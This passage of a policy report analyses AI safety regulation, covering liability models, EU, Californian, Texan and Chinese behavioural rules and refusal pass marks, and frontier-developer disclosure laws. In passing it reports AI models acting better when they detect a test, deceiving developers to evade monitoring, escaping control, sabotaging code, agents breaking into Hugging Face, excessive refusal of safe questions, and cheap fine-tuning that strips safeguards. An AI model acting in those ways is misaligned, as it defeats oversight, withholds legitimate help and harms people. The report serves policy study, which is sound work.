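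Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, while activities that seriously endanger health or the environment need direct regulation. By the same reasoning, liability suits AI harms that are moderate in size and easy to trace, and regulation suits catastrophes. Developers know more than regulators, and this is the one factor that still counts against regulating catastrophes. But it is a better reason to make developers explain and test their precautions than to rely on damages they couldn't pay.

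A legislature can also combine liability with a legal minimum. In the 1983 model, this is usually best when liability is imperfect but still has some effect. The minimum can then be lower than it would be without liability, because the prospect of damages leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If companies can pay for very little of the harm or are very unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing, and the minimum alone has to ensure enough precaution. A legislature could therefore set fairly modest minimums for everyday errors but not for catastrophes.

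### A model of spending on safety

Each company in Shavell's model controls its own risk, whereas in Tsoy's model the risk depends on both the provider and the competing firms that build on its AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. Each firm decides how much more safety training to do with its own data, and the firms compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through penalties and lost reputation. The provider bears none of these costs directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

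More training data makes accidents rarer, but each extra batch helps less than the one before. A firm therefore keeps adding data until the next batch would cost more than it saves. This point is the firm's target:

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

- k is the total amount of safety training that the firm wants its model to have, including what the provider has already done.
- β is how quickly accidents become rarer as training grows. If β is 1, doubling the training halves the accidents.
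- b is what accidents add to the cost of each unit the firm sells when the model has had only one unit of safety training.
- A is how much profit the firm loses for each unit by which its production costs rise. It is larger in a bigger market.
- λ is the price the firm pays for one unit of safety training.

The formula comes from minimising the sum of the profit lost to accidents, Ab/k^β, and the firm's training bill, λ(k − s), where s is the safety the provider supplies. The firm buys only the difference between its target and s, and buys nothing if the provider has already met the target.

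These numbers are invented and do not come from Tsoy's paper. Let β = 1, A = 100, b = 0.04 and λ = 1, and let the provider supply one unit of safety. The firm's target is √4 = 2 units, so it buys one more unit at a cost of 1. Accidents cost it another 2, bringing its total cost to 3.

A legislature that wants total safety to be 2.83 can impose a fine that doubles b, pay a subsidy that halves λ, or require that level by law.

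| Measure | Total safety | Cost to the firm | Money passing between firm and state | Cost without that money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No law | 2 | 3 | None | 3 |
| Fine | 2.83 | 4.66 | Firm pays 1.41 | 3.24 |
| Subsidy | 2.83 | 2.33 | State pays 0.91 | 3.24 |
| Legal minimum | 2.83 | 3.24 | None | 3.24 |

Fines and subsidies only move money between the firm and the state. With these transfers excluded, the cost is 3.24 under every measure (the table's figures are rounded), up from 3 before the measures. The extra 0.24 is worth paying only because accidents also hurt people outside the firm, whose losses the table leaves out. If accidents cost outsiders as much as they cost the firm, each measure lowers the total cost from 5 to 4.66.

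In this simple case, the measures differ mainly in who pays. Tsoy notes that fines and strict minimums cut profits, which could slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise profits but need public money.

The measures stop being equivalent when firms differ and the regulator can't tell them apart. Tsoy's published model assumes identical firms, so this example goes beyond it. Suppose a spelling checker with a b of 0.01 and a medical adviser with a b of 0.16 use the same AI model. Without a law, their targets are 1 and 4. A legal minimum of 2.83 doesn't affect the medical adviser, which is already above it, but raises the spelling checker's costs from 1 to 2.18. A fine that doubles each firm's accident costs raises the targets to 1.41 and 5.66, so the medical adviser improves more. A subsidy that halves the price of training has the same effect on the targets.

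This is a strong argument for fines or subsidies where uses vary widely. A legislature could write a separate minimum for each use, but it would have to know a great deal about all of them. To set a fine, it would also have to estimate the harm to outsiders, because the fine should match that harm, and courts and insurers struggle to price it too.

Fines can also achieve less than their size suggests. In the worked example, a fine that doubles the cost of an accident cuts accidents by 29%. If β were 0.3, so that extra training helped less, the same fine would cut accidents by only 15%.

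### Where the model stops applying

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough to make firms comply. In practice, fines would have to be larger to make up for the accidents that the authorities miss.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk, which is a more serious limit for frontier AI. It covers smaller errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, whose frequency falls in a regular way as training data grows. A developer can't measure how often its AI helps to cause a pandemic the way it can measure how often its chatbot gives bad legal advice.

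The three measures are no longer interchangeable when the harm is a catastrophe. Raising the fine does nothing once it exceeds what the company can pay. A subsidy that covers half the cost of a precaution is also weak if the company sees almost no benefit in the precaution, because it must still pay the other half. A legal minimum is the best of the three here if the regulator knows what to require and can check that the company complies, because it doesn't rely on the company wanting to prevent the harm.

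### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider pays the whole cost of its safety training but gets back only part of the value. In an invented example, a further round of training would cost the provider $3 million and save ten firms $1 million each, or $10 million in total. If the provider could recover only a quarter of this through higher fees, it would get back $2.5 million, less than the $3 million cost, so it would not do the training.

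The ten firms would be willing to pay the $3 million together. But each negotiates its own fee, and only after the provider has decided how much training to do. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem, because the firms would all gain from paying the provider more but don't do so when they negotiate separately. A subsidy to the provider could help, and the state could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

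How the provider charges also affects how much it invests in safety. If it charges per token, the small piece of text by which providers commonly measure use, each extra sale adds to the firm's costs, so the firm sells less and uses the model less. A flat subscription avoids this, earns the provider more and leads it to invest more in safety.

Competition can also push a provider to spend more on safety, so Tsoy doesn't claim that the provider always spends too little. Part of what a firm gains from a safer product is customers taken from its rivals, which is no gain to the industry as a whole. But Tsoy's main measures of what would be best include only companies' profits and consumers' benefit from the goods. They leave out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so they probably understate the real shortfall.

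A law that makes the provider do more may not make the final product safer. In the worked example, if the provider has to supply 1.5 units of safety instead of 1, the firm buys 0.5 units instead of 1, and the total is still 2. A minimum for the provider raises total safety only if it exceeds the total the firms would have reached anyway. A lower minimum can still save money, because the provider does once what every firm would otherwise do for itself.

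Subsidies can go to waste in the same way. If the firms are still buying safety, a modest subsidy to the provider mostly replaces their spending, so it is better to subsidise the firms. If the provider already supplies so much safety that the firms buy none, only a subsidy to the provider raises the total.

### When a weak minimum lowers safety

A minimum safety standard that is too low can be worse than none. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analyse a simplified market in which one company develops a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it, for example for hospitals. Both companies can improve the model's performance and safety. Customers pay more for either improvement, and the companies share the revenue. The developer acts first, knowing what the law will require of the specialist.

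In one of their examples, each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, which two companies split equally. A company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without a law, each company adds 0.25, so total safety is 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose that the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4. Safety then falls to 0.4, even though the market reached 0.5 without the rule. The developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist, which must supply the whole 0.4 before it can sell anything. By adding no safety itself, the developer earns 0.2 at no cost, which is more than 0.1875.

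A well-chosen law can instead leave both companies better off. If the developer must supply 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 from it. An informal promise wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had supplied 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it had promised. The developer would expect this and supply less too.

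A minimum backfires only under certain conditions. Customers must pay for some safety without a law, because otherwise there is none for the law to reduce. The minimum must apply to the specialist, since a minimum for the developer alone never backfires, and it must be no higher than the level of safety the market already reaches. The specialist must also prefer complying to giving up the product. Laufer and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, some weak minimum will backfire in every game of this type where costs are quadratic, as in the example, and each company would invest in both safety and performance without a law.

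Tsoy finds no backfire, and attributes the difference to the quadratic costs and the lack of competition and bargaining in the other model. The lack of bargaining is probably not the main reason. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games in which the companies could negotiate their shares of the revenue, and some minimums still backfired under each of the three bargaining rules they tried.

The models' cost assumptions look more important. In Tsoy's model, every unit of safety costs the firm the same, so the firm raises safety to the same target however little the provider supplies. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, each further unit costs more than the last, so the specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives unless a law requires more. If the developer does less, the product is less safe and the developer earns less. The minimum removes this loss by forcing the specialist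 to make up the difference.

Real firms may resemble either model, but a drafter can reduce the risk of the law backfiring by setting the minimum above current practice and also requiring something of the developer. The risk is smaller for catastrophic harms, because customers pay little for protection against them, so there is little existing effort for a weak law to displace.

### Matching the instrument to the gap

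None of these models includes the race between frontier developers. A subsidy can pay for safety tests but can't restore the lead that a developer loses by running them. A minimum standard that applies to every developer works better, because no developer falls behind the others by complying. A fine could have the same effect if every developer expected it to exceed the value of the lead gained by skipping the tests.

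| Gap in incentives | Instrument that fits best | What it needs to work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate harm to outsiders | Liability, or a fine for each accident | Someone who can trace the harm and put a price on it |
| Harm greater than the company's assets | Legal minimum, with liability as a supplement | A regulator that knows what to require |
| Harm that is hard to trace or thinly spread | Legal minimum | Inspections before anyone is hurt |
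| Danger that companies underestimate | Legal minimum | A regulator with better information than the companies |
| Race for market share | The same minimum for every developer | No strong rival outside the law's reach |
| Safety research that rivals can copy | Subsidy | Public money, and a way to tell safety research from other work |
| Provider not fully paid for making its model safer | Subsidy to the provider, or a minimum above what the firms would reach anyway | Knowledge of how much safety the firms already add |
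| Developer leaving safety work to the firms that adapt its model | Minimums for both the developer and the firms | Levels above current practice |

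## Rules on what a model may do

A company that trains an AI model also decides how the model should behave. OpenAI sets out these decisions in a "model spec" and Anthropic in a "constitution". Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that such choices are often opaque and get too little public input. A behavioural rule lets the legislature make some of these choices. It is the most direct kind of legal minimum, but it works only if the legislature can describe the behaviour well enough for someone to test for it.

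Existing laws and proposals take five forms. Legislatures ban outputs, require responses, ban purposes or set a pass mark for refusals. Some scholars propose that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, should obey the law in general.

### Banned outputs

The EU's AI Act has banned a short list of AI practices since February 2025, but the list left out tools that make fake nude pictures of real people. The European Commission identified this gap in its annual review of the bans, which the Portuguese government's digital portal summarises in *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*. Euronews (2026) reports that the EU had until then treated such images mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency.

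The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to close the gap with a ban that applies from 2 December 2026. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), nobody may market, put into service or use an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without their freely given consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities can take a product off the market.

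The law covers apps whose whole purpose is to undress people, but also, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's client alert, systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible and whose safety measures are inadequate. For general image generators, the ban works much like a duty of care. A developer probably isn't in breach if one clever user extracts one image, but probably is if it has done little to stop a trick that works for anyone. An absolute ban would have been simpler to write, but no developer of a general image generator could be sure of complying with it.

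Legislatures can move quickly on a narrow harm that everyone recognises. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not contain this ban. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The amended law appeared in the EU's official journal by late July.

### Required responses

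California regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator must display a clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled. To run the chatbot, the operator must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243*.

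An inspector can check a required response, such as a crisis referral, by typing a message that should trigger it. Deciding which messages should trigger it is harder. A teenager who writes "I want to kill myself" plainly needs the referral, but one who asks how many painkillers are dangerous may be in crisis or doing homework.

A second Californian law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), goes much further. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must take "reasonable measures to prevent" fourteen behaviours towards them. These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be sentient, discouraging breaks, and "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The act also regulates the product around the model. Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot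 can't send push notifications, and children get at most one hour per session and two hours per day.

Because SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures", a model can give a bad answer without its operator having broken the law. This makes compliance possible but leaves an injured family to argue about what was reasonable. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of specified harmful behaviours. Almost any chatbot is foreseeably capable of one terrible answer in a million conversations, so a strict court could have read the bill as a ban on children using any of them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

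SB 1119 also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, probably in response to complaints that the two laws overlapped. The deletion has no delayed date, so under the usual Californian rule it would take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. Read literally, the statutes would give minors neither set of protections for those six months, although the crisis protocol for all users would continue. A drafter can avoid this gap by giving the repeal and its replacement the same date.

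### Banned purposes

The AI Act's original bans mostly concern what a system is for. *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists manipulating or exploiting people and social scoring (rating people on their conduct or character) among the practices that Article 5 forbids. The ban on manipulation, set out in the EU AI Act's *Prohibited AI Practices*, covers techniques that distort people's behaviour in significantly harmful ways, whether that is their objective or only their effect.

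The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or crime. If careless training produces a chatbot that agrees with users so readily that it endorses one user's plan to kill himself, the Texan ban probably doesn't apply, because the developer never aimed at this. The European ban might.

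Prosecutors can use advertisements, internal messages and design documents to prove a purpose without testing the model. A ban on purposes therefore works well against someone who sells a fraud kit, but it does little about frontier developers, whose most worrying failures are unintended.

### Pass marks for refusals

China has put numbers on how a model should behave. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets three pass marks for AI services that generate text, images or other content for the public:

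- At least 90% of the answers to 1,000 or more test questions must be free of 31 listed risks.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should answer.

The standard is recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates, but it supports the official filing and registration of AI services, so companies have a strong reason to meet it. The 31 risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The questions that a model should answer must include ones on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by having its model avoid politics. A legislature that rejects Chinese censorship could still adopt the two-sided test with a different list. Georgetown University's Center for Security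 and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

China has since added rules on AI services that imitate human companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 relied more on requiring specific responses than on setting pass marks. It would have required services to remind users to pause after two hours and to have a person take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide.

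### Agents that obey the law

An agent that can send emails, move money and write software can break laws that the drafters of chatbot rules did not consider. Kolt and colleagues survey an approach called legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. In its simplest version, an agent follows the rules that would apply to a person doing the same job. For example, an agent that markets a product would not make fraudulent claims, whether or not fraud law applies to software.

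No major jurisdiction has a general requirement that AI models obey the law. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers come closest, because the risks they address include a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But those laws place duties on the developer, not the model. Some scholars propose amending the law to impose duties on AI systems themselves, which might mean treating them as legal actors, as the law treats corporations.

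Anyone drafting a legal alignment requirement would have to answer several questions that Kolt and colleagues set out. One is whose law applies. For example, a user in Texas might tell an agent on a server in Ireland to record a call with someone in California. Texas law allows the recording if one party consents, while California law generally requires everyone to consent. The drafter would also have to decide which areas of law the requirement covers, since an agent that refused every task with some risk of a breach of contract would be useless. Other questions are how the agent should interpret unclear laws and how reliably it must comply. A further difficulty is that many crimes depend on intent, a concept that may not fit software.

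A more basic limit is that much harmful conduct is legal and some laws are unjust. An agent that obeyed every law everywhere would help a dictatorship find its critics if the law required it. Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a lower bound on acceptable behaviour, and say its appeal depends on laws coming from legitimate, accountable institutions.

A modest rule seems workable now. A statute could require companies, before they offer an AI agent, to train it to refuse a few acts that are crimes almost everywhere, such as theft, extortion and breaking into computers, and to test that it refuses them. The duty would fall on the company, so nobody would need to decide whether software can form an intent.

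### From statute to model

A statute changes a model only when engineers turn it into training and tests. The steps below show how a company whose image generator accepts uploaded photographs would do this for the EU's ban on sexual images of real people.

1. Define the category. The ban applies if the image is realistic, the person is identifiable, the content is intimate or sexually explicit, and there is no consent. Cuatrecasas notes an exclusion for edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the nature of a sexual act. Brightening a beach photograph is therefore allowed.
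2. Write the developer's policy. The model can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented. The company must either check consent separately or refuse all such images of real people, and refusing is cheaper. The policy then forbids more than the law does. It also has to settle cases that the law leaves open, such as an oil painting of a naked politician.
3. Train the model. The company trains it on ratings of how well its outputs follow the policy, and can add filters that check each request and each finished image.
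4. Build a test set. The Chinese standard calls for at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, in every language and medium that the service supports. For this ban, the first group should include slang, misspellings and requests that remove one garment at a time. The second should include swimwear catalogues and medical diagrams.
5. Set a pass mark. The ban turns on whether safety measures are adequate and doesn't attach a percentage to that word, so a regulator would have to supply one. China's 95% is an obvious candidate.
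6. Monitor use. The Chinese standard requires companies to watch for attacks, suspend users who keep entering illegal requests, and reassess the service after important updates.

### What a score of 95% proves

Suppose the image generator refuses 285 of 300 forbidden requests, or 95%. Another 300 requests would have given a slightly different score, and the true refusal rate probably lies between about 92% and 97% (the 95% confidence interval). If users make 100,000 such requests a day, a model that refuses 95% of them still produces 5,000 images.

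| Refusals in 300 questions | Score | Range for the true rate | Images produced from 100,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 285 | 95% | 91.9% to 96.9% | 3,100 to 8,100 |
| 293 | 97.7% | 95.3% to 98.9% | 1,100 to 4,700 |
| 300 | 100% | 98.7% to 100% | 0 to 1,300 |

A regulator that wants reasonable assurance of a true rate above 95% should therefore require the model to refuse at least 293 of the 300 questions, the lowest score whose whole range lies above 95%. Even a model that refuses all 300 could still fail more than 1,000 times a day.

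A weak model can also score well by luck. A model that really refuses 93% of forbidden requests has about a 10% chance of scoring 285 or more. If the company may test the model five times with fresh questions and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 42%. A drafter should require companies to report every attempt.

Users can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting an image. Suspending the account after three attempts cuts that to 14%. Real attempts aren't independent, since users learn from each refusal, but monitoring can still prevent harm that a better test score wouldn't.

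This kind of test is too weak for catastrophic harms. A tester would need to ask about 3,000 questions without a single failure to show with 95% confidence that a model answers fewer than one in 1,000 requests for help with a nerve agent. One useful answer to a capable person could be enough for an attack, so refusals can only be one of several barriers.

### Refusing too much

A model that refuses every request scores 100% on a test of whether it refuses forbidden ones. Developers face penalties for harmful answers but seldom for useless ones, so a rule that sets a pass mark only for refusing forbidden requests encourages excessive caution. Röttger and colleagues (2023) built XSTest to measure this caution, using 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

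The Chinese limit on wrongful refusals is a good reply, but a 5% rate can still affect many people. Suppose a service receives 100,000 forbidden requests and a million legitimate questions on sensitive subjects each day. A model that just meets both the 95% and 5% thresholds refuses 95,000 forbidden requests and 50,000 legitimate questions, so about a third of its refusals are mistakes. Some of those legitimate questions probably come from nurses, novelists and victims of abuse, so a regulator should look at who gets refused as well as how often.

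Statutes can also protect particular answers. SB 1119 states that its list of fourteen behaviours doesn't stop a chatbot from giving children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

Companies may withdraw a service instead of adjusting the model. Before China's July rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their human-like custom agents (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026). SB 1119 gives operators a similar incentive to exclude children, because most of its duties would then no longer apply. Excluding children may be right for a chatbot that poses as a romantic partner, but they would lose out if they could no longer use one that helps with schoolwork and happens to meet the definition of a companion.

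### Vague wording

Several terms in these laws have no clear limit. It is unclear, for example, whether a chatbot gives "excessive praise" when it tells a child who got seven out of ten in a spelling test that she is a genius. heise online's *AI Act in practice* makes the same criticism of Article 5, whose undefined terms leave companies and public authorities to work out which practices are illegal. The California Assembly's committee analysis *SB 1119* records the opposite complaint, from a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce, that the bill is overly prescriptive.

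Both complaints can be fair, because specific rules have drawbacks too. It would make little sense for a statute to list the compliments a model may not give. Specific rules also go out of date, and Schuett and colleagues add that they can encourage companies to meet a rule's wording without serving its purpose.

The drafter can keep a general term in the statute and have a regulator publish examples of what it does and doesn't cover, as the European Commission did for Article 5 in non-binding guidelines. It helps to test the wording before enacting it by having several people each read the same 200 conversations and mark the ones that break the rule. If they agree on 95% of them, companies can train a model to follow the rule. If they agree on only 60%, the term needs examples or a narrower definition, because a court would find it just as hard to apply.

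### Free speech

American courts may treat a rule on what a chatbot can say as a restriction on speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. That left the question open, so a careful drafter should assume that at least some output is protected.

Judging by past US Supreme Court rulings, SB 1119's rules on obscene material are fairly safe from being struck down, but its rules on flattery and claims of sentience are more exposed because they restrict ordinary speech according to its content. In 2002 the Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography, partly because making it involved no real child. In 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check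 their visitors' ages.

A drafter can lower the risk by relying on categories of speech that the courts already leave unprotected, such as obscenity and fraud, and by tying every other restriction to evidence of a specific harm. Short factual notices, such as SB 243's statement that the chatbot is not human, are usually easier to defend than bans on opinions. SB 1119 has a severability clause, so the rest of the act can stay in force if a court strikes down one of the fourteen items.

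### Training to the test

A model can score well on a test because it has already seen the questions. The Chinese standard leaves room for this, because companies build their own question banks and the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but the second score is weak evidence of how it handles questions it hasn't seen.

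The regulator should therefore hold a secret set of questions and replace it after each use. If a model refuses 98% of the company's questions but only 88% of the regulator's, it has probably learned the company's questions rather than the rule.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't solve the whole problem, because some AI systems can recognise a safety test, as Kolt and colleagues note. A model that behaves better when it detects a test can pass even if it has never seen the questions. One remedy is to check a random sample of real conversations, with names removed, and compare the failure rate with the test result. This raises privacy problems, but it measures the model's behaviour in real use, which is what the law is meant to regulate.

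### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run a copy on their own computer and retrain it. A little retraining can weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues (2023) undid those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through the company's own service for customising models. Someone with their own copy of a model doesn't need the developer's service, and the developer can't monitor the copy, suspend its user or withdraw it.

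China's standard applies to whoever provides a service. For models that run on a phone or another device, it requires a security module that reviews outputs, keeps logs and receives updates when the device goes online. This requirement works for an app from a known company, but it does nothing about a person who downloads only the weights and runs the model without the module.

The law can require developers to test a model before release in the form a hostile user could give it, for example after a skilled team has spent $10,000 trying to remove the safeguards. If the model then helps with something catastrophic, the developer should not publish the weights, because nobody can recall them. For lesser harms, the law can target the websites that offer altered models to the public and the people who use them to hurt others. This will miss some private users, and a legislature that finds that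 unacceptable has to restrict the release itself.

### Whether the rules change behaviour

No independent study appears to have tested the same services with the same questions before and after one of these laws took effect. The claim that behavioural rules make models safer therefore rests on reasoning and on companies' own accounts. From July 2027, SB 243 will provide some data by requiring operators to report how often they referred users to crisis services. But a rise in referrals could mean either that chatbots had become better at detecting distress or that more users were distressed.

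Researchers could properly test the effect of SB 1119. They could write several hundred conversations now, in which a simulated child talks about dieting, loneliness or self-harm, and run them on the main companion chatbots before and after 1 July 2027, in California and in states without such a law. If harmful replies fell from 20% to 8% in California and from 20% to 13% elsewhere, the law could plausibly explain the extra five-percentage-point fall in California. If companies changed their chatbots for the whole country, the law's effect would look smaller than it was. The researchers would also need to record which model each service was running, since a new model could change the results on its own.

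## Duties to disclose, report and be audited

A legislature that can't describe safe behaviour precisely can leave much of the description to the developer. Under laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since 2025, each large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework, and report certain failures to the state. For example, if a developer's framework promises that virologists will test every new model before release, the developer breaks the law by skipping the test, even though none of these laws mentions virologists.

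### SB 53, duty by duty

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with affiliates such as a parent company, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

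These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines quite narrowly. The 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the $1 billion in property damage, must come from a single incident. In that incident, a model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- escape the control of its developer or user;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

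A million small frauds would probably not count, however much they cost in total.

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

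Every frontier developer must also publish a short report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model card, the technical document that many developers already publish with each model, can serve as the report.

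A model can be dangerous before its release, for instance if it sabotages code it writes for its developer. California therefore requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. The New York and Illinois laws are better drafted because they require the agency to agree to any alternative schedule.

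Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
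- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list leaves out a lot. If a foreign government stole a developer's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and no injuries were reported. Under this definition, whether a developer must report such a break-in depends mainly on whether its agents deceived it and how much danger that revealed, which the developer is the first to judge.

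SB 53 protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who find the same evidence have to rely on general employment law.

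The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

### New York's office and shorter deadline

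New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, then replaced much of its text with that of California's law while keeping several of its own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same definitions as California's law and nearly the same framework, but it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject (New York State Senate, 2026).

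New York developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the period can begin when they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Suppose a developer's logs give it good reason on a Monday to think that it lost control of a model and someone died, and an inquiry confirms this ten days later. In New York, the report is due on the Thursday of the first week. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the inquiry ended, which would give it 25 days from that Monday.

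The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names their main owners and contacts, and they share the office's costs. The office can write rules, and may consider requiring further reports if they would help safety and transparency. This power may be New York's most useful addition, since the office could probably require reports of stolen weights without waiting for the legislature. But the act mentions only further reporting and publication, so the office would have little basis for ordering a developer to make a model safer.

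Besides outside audits, the final act dropped the whistleblower protection in earlier drafts, as MultiState notes.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its requirement for an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York has. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audits start a year later.

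Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's wording, with New York's 72-hour deadline and a similar filing requirement. The Act also provides for an audit.

1. The developer hires an auditor with experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
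2. The auditor sees all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor work on its premises and forbid note-taking or copying.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, assesses its internal controls, and explains the method and the information behind the findings. The lead auditor signs the report.
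4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Unlike the White House Accord, the act makes developers publish the audit findings, so outsiders will at least learn whether an auditor found a serious breach. The act entitles state officials only to the redacted report. The drafters seem to have foreseen that officials would sometimes hold the full version, since they exempted it from public-records requests. Giving officials a right to see it would have been simpler.

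The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the statute, which requires it to follow its own framework. If a developer promises tests by 20 outside experts and uses 12, the auditor should report a deviation, while a developer that promises to consult one employee and does so passes.

### California's two laws on auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI companies. SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for their expertise and independence, and procedures for suspending them. Developers do not have to hire these auditors, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary.

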